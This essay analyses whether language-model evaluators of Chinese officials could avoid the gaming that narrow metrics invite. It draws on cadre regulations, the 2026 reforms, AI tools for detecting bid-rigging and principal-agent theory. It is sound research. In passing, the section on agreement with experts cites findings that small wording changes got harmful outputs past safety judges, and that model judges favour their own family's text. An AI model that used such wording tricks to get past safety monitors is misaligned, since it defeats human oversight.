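# Whether AI Judgment of Officials' Conduct Could Escape the Gaming of Narrow Metrics

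## How officials are assessed and how they game the assessment

Governments assess their officials to decide whom to promote, reward, warn or remove. They often rely on narrow metrics, numbers that each record one or a few parts of the job, such as a growth rate or a count of accidents. Officials learn which numbers matter and work to improve them, sometimes at the expense of what the numbers were meant to measure. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could allow a different approach. An AI evaluator (a language model together with its instructions and data) could read an official's reports and messages alongside evidence of results, and rate the official's conduct as a whole. This would be a holistic assessment, a single judgment formed from many kinds of evidence with no fixed formula for weighing them. It might leave officials less to game, but they might also learn to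 please the AI.

China supplies most of the administrative evidence on the question, because its system of rating officials is the best documented among autocracies.

### Why a ruler depends on officials' reports

Economists call the one who wants work done the principal and the one who does it the agent. Here the principal is a ruler or a ministry and the agent is an official, who knows more about the work than the principal does. For example, a county head knows whether the new sewage plant runs, but the provincial government knows only what the county head reported.

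In a democracy, outsiders close part of that gap. Residents who can smell the river can vote, and opposition politicians and reporters have their own reasons to investigate. None of them depends on the local government for a job. A ruler without competitive elections or a free press has to rely mostly on reports from lower officials, who know that their careers depend on what they write. The problem gets worse as the reports move up. A city compiles its figures from its counties' figures, and good county results make the city look good too, so hardly anyone in the chain gains by correcting an exaggeration.

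HK01's *解讀五中全會｜《決議》九大看點 紀監委權力加大強化* (2026) makes much the same point about the Chinese Communist Party. It argues that the party has to police itself because China has no rival parties to check it and public scrutiny has trouble reaching the core of power inside it. The central authorities send out inspection teams, audit accounts and receive citizens' petitions, but officials staff those channels too, and inspectors can cover only a limited number of counties at once. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, was already complaining in 2012 that this system draws officials' attention upward. He told an audience in rural Hebei that cadres, the officials subject to the party's personnel system, should not keep their eyes turned upward all the time, in remarks that a university mathematics school reprinted for its party members in *数学科学学院党员学习材料* (2026).

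### Numeric targets and qualitative criteria

Superiors assess Chinese cadres on both numerical targets and qualitative criteria. They set targets for results, divide them among officials at the level below, and strongly reward those who meet them. The political scientist Gao Jie analysed this arrangement in *Pernicious Manipulation of Performance Measures in China's Cadre Evaluation System* (2015). Targets also tend to rise as they pass down the hierarchy. In a January 2026 speech, Xi criticised localities and departments that add extra at every level when they draw up plans, as the Hong Kong columnist Ji Xiaohua reported in *中国观察：选拔敢打硬仗干部 决不重用老好人* (2026). To take invented figures, if the centre plans for 5 per cent growth, and province, city and county each add half a point to look keen, the county has promised 6.5 per cent before anyone has asked whether its economy can grow that fast.

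The party's regulation on assessing leading cadres, *党政领导干部考核工作条例*, sets out the qualitative criteria. It took effect on 7 April 2019, replacing rules from 1998 and 2009, and applies to leaders at county level and above. Assessors look at their political quality, ability, results and conduct. For an individual leader, the criteria fall under five headings: virtue, ability, diligence, results and integrity. Virtue includes loyalty to the party as well as private morals. Ability includes how the person handled emergencies and protests. Diligence includes readiness to take on responsibility. Even the "results" heading only partly measures output, since party secretaries are judged first on their success in building up the party organisation.

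The same regulation also uses numbers. Localities set indicators and weights for economic and social development, with extra weight for work safety, social stability and new debt, and leaders get quantifiable targets with someone accountable for them. But article 29 requires assessors to combine the figures with qualitative analysis. They must separate an official's own effort from favourable circumstances, weigh growth against what was given up to achieve it, and consider achievements that are not yet visible. They must not judge officials simply by GDP rankings or vote counts.

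The yearly assessment goes roughly like this:

1. The leader reports on the year's work at a meeting.
2. Colleagues and others who know the work fill in rating forms.
3. Assessors interview people one by one.
4. Where they see a need, they check documents, collect data and visit sites.
5. They analyse the whole and settle on one of four grades, from "excellent" to "incompetent".

An official graded "excellent" three years in a row receives a merit citation and priority for promotion over otherwise equal candidates, while one graded "incompetent" for a single year is demoted one rank. Normally no more than 25 per cent of the leaders under assessment can be graded "excellent", so they compete for the top grade. The limit rises to 30 per cent within a leadership team that is itself graded "excellent" and falls to 15 per cent within a "poor" one, so colleagues also share an interest in making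 the team's record look good.

A party committee that follows these rules already assesses officials holistically, so AI changes who could do the judging. The regulation's drafters evidently worried about the human judges. Assessors may not rate cadres by personal likes and dislikes or use the assessment for private gain, and they must sign their material and are responsible for its accuracy. They also have limited time, and assessing each leader thoroughly takes many interviews and site visits. A language model could read far more than they can, and AI tools are already in use for parts of the work.

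### Gaming, harmful and harmless

Gaming means raising one's assessment without a matching rise in what the principal wants. An official can fake the figures, shift effort towards whatever is assessed, or polish the record. Vice-premier He Lifeng's *推动干部树立和践行正确政绩观* (*People's Daily*, November 2026) describes current examples of each. According to the article, some officials fabricate their figures for investment, foreign trade and new businesses. Some put up tall buildings and grand squares but neglect the pipes underneath. Others put their energy into leaving a paper trail, which is then accepted in place of the result.

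Among these behaviours, Gao distinguishes pernicious gaming, in which officials sacrifice the public interest to meet a target, from benign gaming, in which they manipulate the assessment without harming the public interest.

The southern city of Liuzhou is a case of serious harm, though not one of Gao's. Zheng Junkang, then the city's party secretary, started building urban rail lines in 2016, and by 2018 the plan had grown to seven lines and 226 kilometres, largely on borrowed money. The money ran short, and work began to stop in 2022, leaving the city full of unfinished concrete pillars. In November 2024 a court sentenced Zheng to sixteen and a half years in prison. Taiwan's United Daily News, in *執政偏差釀浪費 習近平要求全黨落實正確政績觀教育*, presents the railway as a typical product of officials chasing promotion through showy projects. That motive is the newspaper's interpretation; Zheng was reportedly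 sentenced for borrowing and building without the central government's approval. The case fits Gao's definition imperfectly, because a light railway is a visible achievement but not necessarily a numerical target. This makes it more relevant to AI judgment, because a judge who looks at the whole of an official's work can also be impressed by a railway.

Harmless gaming rarely makes the news, so this example is invented. A county safety office meets its yearly inspection quota by October. Its staff keep inspecting in November and December but file those reports in January so that they count toward next year's quota. The delay makes nobody less safe and only misleads the province slightly about when the inspections happened.

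An official's score can be written as M = Q + G, where Q is the real quality of the work and G is whatever gaming adds. Benign gaming raises G and leaves Q unchanged. Pernicious gaming raises G by lowering Q, as when an official spends the money for drains on a public square. Benign gaming can still do less visible damage. If every official padded the score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, but some pad more than others, so the wrong people get promoted.

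This is one way Goodhart's law arises. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once the authorities used them for control. More generally, a proxy, meaning anything one measures or judges in place of what one really wants, tends to become a worse guide once rewards depend on it. Suppose that well-run counties grow faster, so that growth is a fair sign of a well-run county as long as nobody's promotion depends on it. Once promotions depend on growth, officials discover that borrowing also produces it, at least for a few years. The worst-run counties have the most reason to borrow because they have no better way to keep up. After a while, the province can learn very little from a high growth rate about how well a county is run.

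The law isn't limited to numbers. A party committee's verdict is a proxy for good work, and so is an AI evaluator's. But the law describes a tendency, and how much a proxy degrades depends on how easily people can improve their results on it without doing better work. Holistic judgment might be harder to game in this way, and economists have a formal model of how people shift effort between tasks that helps to predict when it would be.

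To explain why officials game their assessments, He Lifeng starts with character, citing weak commitment to the party and a weak sense of public purpose, and comes to shortcomings in assessment and supervision last. Gao mainly blames the system's design. She argues that pernicious gaming comes from combining targets imposed from above with strong rewards for meeting them, and that in practice the system all but forces local officials to misrepresent their performance even when they know the public will suffer. If she is right, urging officials to behave better will do little, and replacing the targets with an AI's judgment would remove only part of the cause, because the strong rewards would remain.

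### The changes of 2026

China's leaders have spent much of 2026 trying to get away from narrow metrics by other means. In February the party leadership ordered a campaign for a "correct view of political performance", aimed at leaders from county level up. *China shifts cadre-appraisal metrics away from pure GDP growth, resetting mindsets* (Chen, 2026) reported analysts' view that Beijing wanted to play down headline growth. Participants had to study, look for faults in their own work and correct them. They also had to find existing rules that rewarded the wrong things and revise or scrap them, according to *中共中央發文整頓「政績觀」…聚焦縣處級以上幹部 春節假期後啟動* (United Daily News). This review of the rules is the part of the campaign closest to Gao's concern with design.

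The effort involved 12 central guidance groups and 2,084 local supervision groups, according to *创造经得起实践、人民、历史检验的实绩* by the Xinhua reporters Yang, Sun and Fan (2026). The article quotes Xi as explaining that the party had talked about and worked on the matter for years, with some success, but inspections and investigations still turned up many serious problems.

The party journal *Qiushi* republished cases that included a county with yearly revenue of 300 to 400 million yuan that borrowed more than 700 million for a venture-capital park and lost heavily on it. The journal's good example was the clean-up of a polluted stream in Chongqing, according to the English digest *practising a correct view of political performance*. Officials were to do more of the useful work that usually goes unnoticed, and assessors would need a way to recognise it.

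In late August the party declared the campaign basically complete. The Singapore daily Lianhe Zaobao reported in *习近平强调树立重实干重实绩的选人用人导向* that Xi's instructions at that point were to keep using assessment to steer officials and to tailor the criteria better to different places and posts. This approach keeps the indicators and tries to repair them. By November two official accounts of progress seemed to conflict. Wang and Wang (2026), in *全面从严治党关键在从严治吏*, wrote for Xinhua that the habit of appointing people by votes, scores, GDP and age alone had gradually broken down. The same week, He Lifeng wrote that some officials still believed that "numbers make officials, and officials make numbers". Both can be true, and a few months is too short to judge a campaign. Still, Gao's account better explains why faked figures have persisted after years of such efforts than does the view that officials mainly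 need better values.

The rules for selecting officials changed in the autumn, when the party's Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October and adopted a long resolution on party discipline. Xinhua released the text on 1 November as *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2026). Under its section on cadres, personnel departments must judge candidates by their consistent conduct and by how they behave at critical moments and under difficulty. Age, degrees and seniority, which are also narrow metrics, must not decide the matter alone, as Lianhe Zaobao reported in *中共要求选拔干部不唯年龄学历 防止频繁调整岗位* (2026). Xie Maosong of Tsinghua University told the *South China Morning Post*, in comments retold in Soha's *Trung Quốc trước thềm sự kiện lớn*, that Beijing had long seen a problem with flatterers and with people who only polish their CVs. He added that rotating officials quickly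 through posts had encouraged short-term vanity projects on borrowed money and left successors to deal with the consequences.

Another passage calls for more holistic judgment. The Central Committee wants assessors to judge a cadre's "party spirit", roughly loyalty and moral character, from daily work, personal speech and behaviour, social contacts and family life. Assessors are to gather the views of superiors, peers, subordinates and the public, and the findings are to count in promotions (HK01, *五中全會《決定》全文公布*).

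Almost none of that is numerical, yet the leadership plainly expects officials to game it. The resolution also demands the removal of "two-faced" people. According to HK01's summary of an article by Xi from shortly before the meeting, such people declare their loyalty quickly and loudly, then ignore orders. The 2019 regulation already listed big pledges with little action among the grounds for an "incompetent" grade. So the party has also encountered gaming in qualitative assessments, where officials put on the attitude that the assessor hopes to see.

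### Three possible answers

Would an AI evaluator do better than the numbers, or than the party committee? There are three possible answers.

- **AI judgment escapes gaming.** The evaluator takes in so much of an official's work that the only practical way to a better verdict is to do the job better. In the notation above, G falls to almost nothing.
- **AI judgment reduces gaming.** Officials still find tricks, but the tricks cost more or gain less, and the verdict follows real performance more closely than the old metrics did.
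- **AI judgment moves gaming to a new target.** Officials stop working on the growth figure and start working on whatever sways the evaluator, for instance the wording of their reports. G is as large as before and possibly harder to spot.

The last two answers may well both be partly right, with gaming shifting to a new target and also shrinking somewhat. Telling the answers apart would require comparing the AI's verdicts with independent evidence about results, which the official neither writes nor controls. The comparison would have to cover several rounds of assessment, because in the first round officials have not yet learned what the AI rates highly.

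## What a holistic AI assessment consists of and what is in use

An AI evaluator would take over human assessors' work of collecting material about an official, reading it, weighing it and deciding on a grade. How easily an official could game the result depends on the choices made at each step by whoever sets up the system.

### From a file to a rating

Take an invented official called Lin, who runs a county's water bureau. Her province wants a language model to assess her year.

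The province would first have to collect Lin's documents (such as her annual report, budgets, contracts and minutes), her messages to staff and other departments, and records of outcomes such as water tests, burst pipes and residents' complaints. Lin and her staff write nearly all the documents and many of the messages, so independent evidence has to come mainly from the outcome records, and those are independent only if someone outside the bureau keeps them. Different offices also hold different records and may not want to share them. *数智赋能纪检监察监督的现实困境与优化路径* (Wang Lehang and Li Hongquan, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in party discipline work, where digital rules clash with how organisations actually run and worsen the barriers inside them.

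Software then turns the material into text and passes it to the model, which can take in only so much at once. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study of language models as graders. One specialised grading model could handle 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), while some of the records they wanted to grade ran to tens of thousands. Newer models take in far more, but a year of a bureau's messages could still exceed their limits. The software would then have to summarise the file in pieces or search it for passages that look relevant, and either way the evaluator would not see some of the evidence.

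Along with the file, the model gets instructions. These normally state the task, the criteria, the scale and what each point on the scale means. If the criteria form a written list to score by, that list is a rubric. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a critical paper on model judges, borrow a general formula for the process from an earlier survey. In words, it is:

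(result, explanation, feedback) = J(type, criteria, item, references)

J is the evaluator. The item is Lin's file, and the references are optional examples to compare it with, such as the file of a bureau that everyone agrees is well run. The type is whether the model looks at one file alone, two side by side or a whole list. The type matters in China because "excellent" grades are usually capped at 25 per cent. A model that reads one file at a time can't keep to the cap, so somebody would have to rank the officials afterwards.

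The model generates a verdict the way it generates any other text, as a continuation of the instructions and the file, so the file's wording, as well as its facts, can sway the verdict.

Finally, the written judgment has to become a rating. The model may write two pages about Lin, but the province needs one of four grades. Either the model picks the grade or a human does after reading the pages. Most of the detail is lost in this step, and Lin's promotion or demotion depends on the grade. A human who has to sign the grade may catch mistakes, or may sign whatever the model suggests because forty other files are waiting.

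### Flagging, scoring and judging

People use "AI assessment" for three tasks. Flagging means checking whether something in the record breaks a stated rule. Scoring means rating the work on each item of a rubric. Holistic assessment means judging conduct as a whole by weighing all the evidence together.

Suppose Lin's file shows that a water main burst in July and that she bought new pipe through two contracts of 2.4 million yuan each, although county rules require an open tender for purchases above 4 million. It also shows that complaints to her bureau rose from 300 to 500 over the year. Her annual report is thin and arrived late.

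A flagging system adds the two contracts together, gets 4.8 million and raises an alert. The alert is correct, but it would be the same if Lin had split the purchase to help a cousin who sells pipe.

A scoring system might rate her from 0 to 10 on water service, budget control, complaints and paperwork, with water service weighted at 40 per cent and the others at 20 per cent each. If she gets 6, 8, 3 and 4, her total is 2.4 + 1.6 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 5.4, which is mediocre.

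An evaluator that judges the whole file would also read Lin's messages. They show that half the town had no water in July and that she told the finance office about the split contracts the same day. They also show that 200 of the complaints were old ones that her predecessor had marked as solved and she had reopened. So the rise in complaints, which cost her points under the rubric, is evidence of good work. The evaluator might conclude that Lin is a good official who should have asked for an emergency exemption. That conclusion might be wrong, since she could have written those messages with a future reader in mind.

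The rubric in this example has turned back into a set of metrics. The total is S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where each s is the score on one item and each w is its fixed weight. Lin can work out what to do from the weights. Two clerks could raise her paperwork score from 4 to 9 in a month, which adds 1.0 to the total. Raising water service from 6 to 7 would use up the year's repair budget and add only 0.4. She also learns never to reopen an old complaint. However well the language model reads each item, an extra point for paperwork is worth 0.2 whatever state the pipes are in. An evaluator that judged the bureau as a whole could give very little credit for perfect paperwork if the pipes were leaking.

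The boundary is blurry in practice. Some rubrics have no weights and only describe what good work looks like at each level, so the evaluator decides how much each criterion counts. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which model judges gave some criteria more importance than others without being told to. If these preferences stay the same from file to file, they act as hidden weights. Officials could discover them, though it would take longer than reading a published formula.

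Governments will want fixed weights anyway, because an official can see where her 5.4 came from and appeal against it. But fixed weights may make the scores less accurate. Dev and colleagues compared a single whole rubric with a version that a model had split into sub-criteria, weighted by a computer search for the best weights. On one task, judging how far chatbots had gone along with harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average error was about 10 per cent of the scale with the whole rubric, 24 per cent with the split version and 44 per cent with a longer, more elaborate rubric. On school essays the same model did about equally well with all three. Nobody in the study was trying to game the graders, so these results concern accuracy only.

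### What governments have deployed

The best-documented Chinese system works on public tenders in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province. The city's public resource trading centre developed it in 2024 with the AI company iFLYTEK, using 290 legal documents and 82.9 terabytes of data that included past tenders and bids. The figures below are the officials' own, as reported in People's Daily Online's *AI sparks regulatory revolution in bidding in east China province*:

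- Since the start of 2025 the system has audited about 36,000 tender documents and flagged 3,264 questionable clauses, such as requirements that quietly exclude some bidders.
- Human experts later reviewed 657 of the projects it had monitored and, in the report's words, showed a "unanimous" adoption rate of 91.17 per cent, which works out to 599 projects.
- Its alerts have helped the authorities to crack 324 cases of collusion.

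In one sewer project, the system found 456 matching passages, 101 identical images and 44 shared typos in two supposedly independent bids. That is impressive, and a human with a day to read both bids would find it difficult. The adoption rate is harder to interpret. If the experts could see the AI's findings during their review, as the panel could in a lift procurement described in the same article, agreeing was easier than disagreeing. A stricter test would have the experts review the documents first and then compare their findings with the AI's. The rate also doesn't measure how many bad clauses both the AI and the experts missed.

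In February 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, and seven other agencies told the rest of the country to follow. According to NDTV's *China Enlists AI To Sniff Out Corruption In Public Bidding*, they want AI tools to flag irregular documents, look for signs of bid-rigging and generate recommendations with "human-like" reasoning. Selected provinces and cities are to have the main uses in place by the end of 2026, and the whole country by the end of 2027. The tools are also to supervise the decisions of review committees, so AI starts to check the people who evaluate bids as well as the bids themselves. However, it checks only how they handle one kind of decision, and the authorities receive the findings as leads.

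Discipline inspection, the party's internal policing, works in much the same way. Yang (2026) reports in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* that its central commission called in January 2026 for more use of technology, with an emphasis on lawful and regulated application. The showcase example is Feng Jiang, who managed state assets in Zhejiang province. A system reviewing old data on a lighting project found that the winner among 26 bidders had a suspiciously high score. Investigators followed up and found that Feng had taken bribes as a go-between for bidders and review committees. A court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

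*用AI查贪官*, from the commentary column 马江博说趋势 (2026), explains that this "AI" still works mainly by comparing records against rules that people have written. Much of it has little to do with language models. Staff in Zhejiang wrote over 300 rules based on the tricks used in more than 1,000 past cases. Elsewhere in the province, a system caught a village official who was drawing a public subsidy and unemployment benefit at the same time. Each payment looked proper in its own department's records, and the problem appeared only when someone put the records together. Language models mostly help with guidance and drafting documents, and the central commission said in June that it would develop them "steadily and prudently".

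Alerts also need a lot of checking. According to Zhejiang's official figures in the same column, 73 per cent of the 198,000 red alerts issued up to August 2025 proved correct. If the province had marked officials down on alerts alone, roughly one mark in four would have been unfounded. Other places report a much lower yield. In an opinion essay that Cowhig (2026) translated in *2026: AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption, Oversight Expansion and Improving Government Efficiency*, Lü Jingsheng writes that 43 data models in the city of Jingmen flagged more than 3,900 suspicious entries and produced 85 leads. Lü also describes Qingjian, a language model from Southeast University that can analyse integrity risks and help investigators at each stage of a case. This is a little closer to judgment, but Lü does not describe it as grading officials.

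The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued by two agencies in October 2025, set the rules for language models in government. They list 13 uses, including answering the public's questions, drafting documents, assisting law enforcement, warning of disasters and reviewing projects, but not rating officials. The closest listed use is policy assessment, in which a model gathers public feedback and economic data to estimate whether a policy has worked. Departments must treat models as "supportive" and guard against invented output, for instance through human review. They must also keep state and work secrets out of unclassified models, which could exclude a good part of a senior official's file.

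The guidelines don't forbid departments from using a language model to assess their staff. The 13 uses they list are only the main ones, offered for reference, and the document addresses government departments, whereas party committees control the assessment of cadres. But a brief search, confined to China, found no documented system that uses a language model to rate officials' overall conduct. A party body could be running one without disclosing it, and other countries may have such systems.

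Some existing uses of AI are related to holistic assessment. Chen Yasheng and colleagues (2024), in *审计大模型的构建及应用研究*, used a language model in an audit of employees who ran side businesses against the rules, which is another case of flagging. In the United States, researchers working with the Air Force's officer training school analysed applicants' own accounts of their past duties, achievements and goals. The analysis improved predictions of their performance in training and on the job, according to a review by Chen Lijun and Zhang Shimin (2026), *新一代人工智能技术与公共人力资源管理*. Predicting who will become a good officer from what applicants write about themselves is different from judging what an official has done. Chen and Zhang say research on the newer AI in public personnel management is still at an early stage. They suggest keeping humans in charge of selecting civil servants, with a human check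 on the AI's output and a log of each decision.

So the evidence on holistic AI assessment has to come from other fields, where models already grade people's work.

### How well model judges agree with experts

Dev and colleagues tested five models on four sets of written work that experts had already graded. They measured error as the average gap between the model's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale, so 0 is perfect agreement. On 235 argumentative essays by American school pupils, graded from 1 to 6, the best model, GPT-4o, had an error of 0.119, or a bit over half a point. Three office assistants, who graded a sample of 47 essays after some training, had an error of 0.159. On 48 answers to specialist biology questions, GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.120, compared with 0.187 for three people with little background in biology, though the model's advantage was no longer statistically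 significant once the analysis allowed for differences between individual graders.

These models are now old, and three amateurs per task is a small comparison group. Still, the results suggest that a language model can apply a rubric about as well as a careful non-expert, at less than a thousandth of the cost by the study's rough estimate. That is a serious argument for using one in a province with thousands of files.

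The cadre system has four grades, so three steps separate the top from the bottom, and an error of 0.12 on that scale equals 0.36 of a step. If every mistake were exactly one grade, about one official in three would get the wrong grade. Nobody has measured the actual share, and I don't expect it to be lower.

An essay is easier to grade than a career because everything the grader has to judge is on the page. Lin's file contains only descriptions of her work, and the grader can't see the pipes themselves because they are underground.

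Chehbouni and colleagues object to validating model judges by their agreement with people. They draw on measurement theory, the branch of social science that studies whether measurements capture what they are meant to, which distinguishes reliability from validity. An evaluator is reliable if it gives Lin the same grade each time it reads her file, and valid if the grade reflects how well she ran the bureau. An evaluator that always favours long reports is reliable but not valid.

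Agreement with human experts is one sign of validity, but a weak one if the experts are inconsistent. Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed how researchers had used a well-known collection of human-graded news summaries. The original graders compared five summaries at a time for qualities such as fluency, on a five-point scale. Later studies had models grade summaries singly or in pairs, on different scales, and one study gave the model no definition of fluency. Researchers did not measure even fluency consistently, and "virtue" and "diligence" in the cadre regulation will be much harder to measure consistently.

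Models also mix up separate criteria, for instance by letting fluency affect the score for relevance. A model assessing officials might therefore judge a county to be well run because its report is well written. The model's explanation may not reveal the mistake. Such explanations usually sound plausible, but the studies that Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed had not checked whether the stated reasons had produced the score.

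Model judges also tend to favour text from their own family of models, a bias that could matter particularly in China. Under the October 2025 guidelines, county governments should in principle use the same models as the government above them, and drafting documents is one of the approved uses. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) reported that at least 72 local governments had already deployed the Chinese model DeepSeek by March 2025, mostly for services to residents and businesses. If a province also used its model to assess officials, the model would be grading reports it had helped to write. Lin, who writes her own reports, could lose out to a colleague who uses the model, even though neither is trying to game the assessment.

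Most of these objections also apply to human assessors. A party committee can mistake good prose for good work, and its members may give reasons that aren't their real ones. The objections are reasons to test an AI evaluator properly before relying on it, but they don't show whether it would do better or worse than the committee.

### Why agreement does not show resistance to gaming

Suppose a province has 100 counties, 50 well run and 50 badly run. Well-run counties tend to write detailed reports because they have more to report, so 45 of them do, compared with 5 of the badly run ones. An evaluator that approves every detailed report and rejects the rest will match expert inspectors' judgments on 90 of the 100 counties. Pleased with this result, the province ties promotions to the evaluator's verdicts. The next year, all 100 counties send in detailed reports. The unchanged evaluator approves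 them all and matches the inspectors on only 50, which is no better than chance.

In the notation M = Q + G, the first year's test compared the score M with real quality Q while G was close to zero. It couldn't measure how large G would become once officials had a reason to produce it. The RAND study has the same limit, because its pupils weren't trying to please GPT-4o when they wrote their essays. A model judge's accuracy can collapse when someone sets out to fool it. Chehbouni and colleagues cite an experiment in which small changes of wording got up to 100 per cent of harmful outputs past safety judges.

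Repeating the comparison in the second year would help only if the inspectors visit the counties. If they stay in the provincial capital and read the same detailed reports as the AI, the padding may fool them too, and agreement could stay at 90 per cent even though both the inspectors and the AI are wrong.

Colluding bidders do want to deceive Hefei's system, but the 324 cases include only the collusion that the authorities found. Bidders who had a language model reword each bid would leave no shared typos and would not be among those cases.

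## Why judging many things at once should be harder to game

Tests on records that nobody was gaming can't show how an evaluator will hold up once promotions depend on it. There are theoretical reasons, though, to expect a broad judgment to hold up better than a narrow metric. The optimistic argument has four premises:

1. Gaming exploits work that the principal values but does not measure.
2. An AI evaluator takes in more of that work than a metric does.
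3. A fake has to agree with many records at once, which makes it more expensive.
4. Without a published formula, officials have no exact target.

If all four premises hold, doing the job better is often the easiest way to get a better verdict. Each premise fails under some condition, and economists and computer scientists have worked out several of these conditions quite precisely.

### Work that nobody measures

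*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard theory of how people divide effort between tasks. Its running example is the American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills and drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, an agent divides attention among several tasks, so rewarding one draws effort away from the rest. The harder the other tasks are to measure, therefore, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be.

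Sometimes it is best to offer no bonus at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder who is renovating a house. The owner can easily check whether he finishes on time but can't measure his care and attention to detail, and without any care the job is worthless. A bonus for punctuality would make him rush, so the owner does best to pay a fixed price, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. This works because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work willingly and divide it as they are asked. The cadre system does nearly the opposite. It strongly rewards officials for meeting measurable targets, even though much of their important work is hard to measure.

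The first premise describes one kind of gaming, the shifting of effort, well, but it doesn't cover faking. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught passing her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating, a case that Holmstrom and Milgrom mention in a footnote. She faked the result that the state measured, as Chinese officials do when they invent investment figures. The premise fails wherever an official can easily falsify the measured item, and then measuring more things helps only if some other record contradicts the false one.

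### What breadth is worth

A small example shows how much a broader judgment could gain. Lin, the hypothetical head of a county water bureau, has two tasks: connecting new customers and maintaining old pipes. Each unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the province. Effort of size a on a task costs her a²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The surplus is the value of her work minus the cost of her effort. A bonus, which can represent a better chance of promotion as well as cash, doesn't change the surplus because it only transfers value from the province to Lin.

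**The best attainable result.** An extra bit of effort on a task is worth 1 and costs a, so effort should rise until a = 1. Each task then produces a value of 1 at an effort cost of ½, leaving a surplus of ½, so the total surplus from both tasks is 1.

Suppose that the province uses a narrow metric, counting only new connections and paying a bonus of s for each unit. Lin raises her effort on connections until the extra cost equals the bonus, so a₁ = s, and she does not maintain the pipes. The surplus is s − s²/2, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 at s = 1. The other half of the possible value is lost because of the neglected maintenance.

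**A broader judgment.** Now an AI evaluator reads Lin's file and gives maintenance half the weight it gives connections, so its verdict is M = a₁ + ½a₂. For a bonus of s per point, Lin chooses a₁ = s and a₂ = s/2. The surplus is 1.5s − ½(s² + s²/4), or 1.5s − 0.625s². The best bonus is s = 1.2, which gives a surplus of 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9. Lin still does too many connections (1.2) and too little maintenance (0.6), but most of the loss is gone. The best bonus has also risen from 1 to 1.2, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict, because rewards do less damage when more of the work is measured.

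**A broader judgment that polishing can sway.** Suppose Lin can also polish her file, which costs her as much as real work but benefits no one, and that polishing raises the verdict as much as new connections do. Then M = a₁ + ½a₂ + a₃, where a₃ is the polishing. She chooses a₃ = s, which adds s²/2 to the cost and nothing to the value, so the surplus becomes 1.5s − 1.125s². The best bonus falls to 2/3, which gives a surplus of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, no better than under the narrow metric.

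That last figure also assumes that the province knows about the polishing and so has cut the bonus. If it still pays 1.2 because it believes the verdict reflects real work, the surplus falls to 1.8 − 1.62 = 0.18. A province that trusts its new evaluator too much could therefore end up with a much smaller surplus than it started with.

All of these figures follow from a general formula in Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*. If the verdict gives weight 1 to connections, weight w to maintenance and weight p to polishing, the surplus at the best bonus is:

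(1 + w)² / [2(1 + w² + p²)]

With w = 0.5, it is 0.9 when p = 0, 0.75 when p = 0.5 and 0.5 when p = 1. The broad judgment beats the narrow metric only if 2w is greater than p². Breadth helps when it adds enough sensitivity to real work to make up for the added sensitivity to presentation.

One weak spot has fairly little effect on whether the condition holds if p is small, because p² is then small too, but several weak spots add up. If there are four separate ways to polish a file and the verdict responds to each at only half strength, the squares of those four responses sum to 1 and the surplus is again 0.5. A file of reports, minutes and messages can be polished in many more places than a growth figure can.

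On the other hand, the example favors the narrow metric by assuming that nobody can fake it. If Lin could inflate the number of new connections as easily as she could make them, the narrow metric would yield only 0.25. In this model, a broad judgment always does better than the metric it replaces if it is no easier to game. So the case for AI evaluation is strongest where the existing numbers are already badly corrupted, and He Lifeng's examples suggest that some of China's numbers are.

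### Distortion, noise and shared hours

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) describes performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk. Distortion is the mismatch between what a measure rewards and what the principal values. In a geometric form that Budde adapts from Baker's work, one arrow represents how much the principal values each activity, and another represents how strongly the measure responds to each. The measure can deliver a share of the possible surplus equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the arrows. The angle is 45 degrees for the count of new connections, which gives a share of 0.5, and about 18 degrees for the clean broad judgment, which gives 0.9. Polishing at full strength returns the broad judgment's angle to 45 degrees.

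Risk comes from random error in the measure. Officials dislike having their careers depend on luck, so the principal has to weaken the reward when the measure is noisy. In Budde's formula this adds a term rσ² beside p², where r is how much the official dislikes risk and σ² is the variance of the error. Noise therefore does the same kind of damage as polishing, and the condition for breadth to help becomes 2w > p² + rσ², still assuming the narrow metric is exact. Holmstrom and Milgrom had noticed that, in their model, one can choose the cost of manipulation so that the best rewards are exactly what they would be with random error. Language models can give different grades to the same file if someone rewords it, and a province would lose part of what it gained from breadth to this inconsistency.

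The figures also assume that effort on one task doesn't make the other easier or harder. If Lin instead had one pool of hours and didn't care where she spent them, she would spend every hour on whatever earned the most points. An evaluator that gave maintenance half weight would get no maintenance, and the broad judgment would be worth no more than the narrow one. She would be willing to do maintenance only if it got full weight. But tasks can also help each other, as when a crew digging for a new connection inspects the old pipe next to it. In one of Budde's examples, a distorted measure delivers half of the possible surplus when the tasks are independent and three quarters when they help each other.

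For the second premise to hold, the evaluator must not only notice neglected work but also give it something close to its real importance, and the evaluator's extra material must depend on that work. A year of Lin's messages is a lot of extra material, but if she wrote them with the evaluator in mind, they may raise p much more than w. Water tests from an outside laboratory would mostly raise w.

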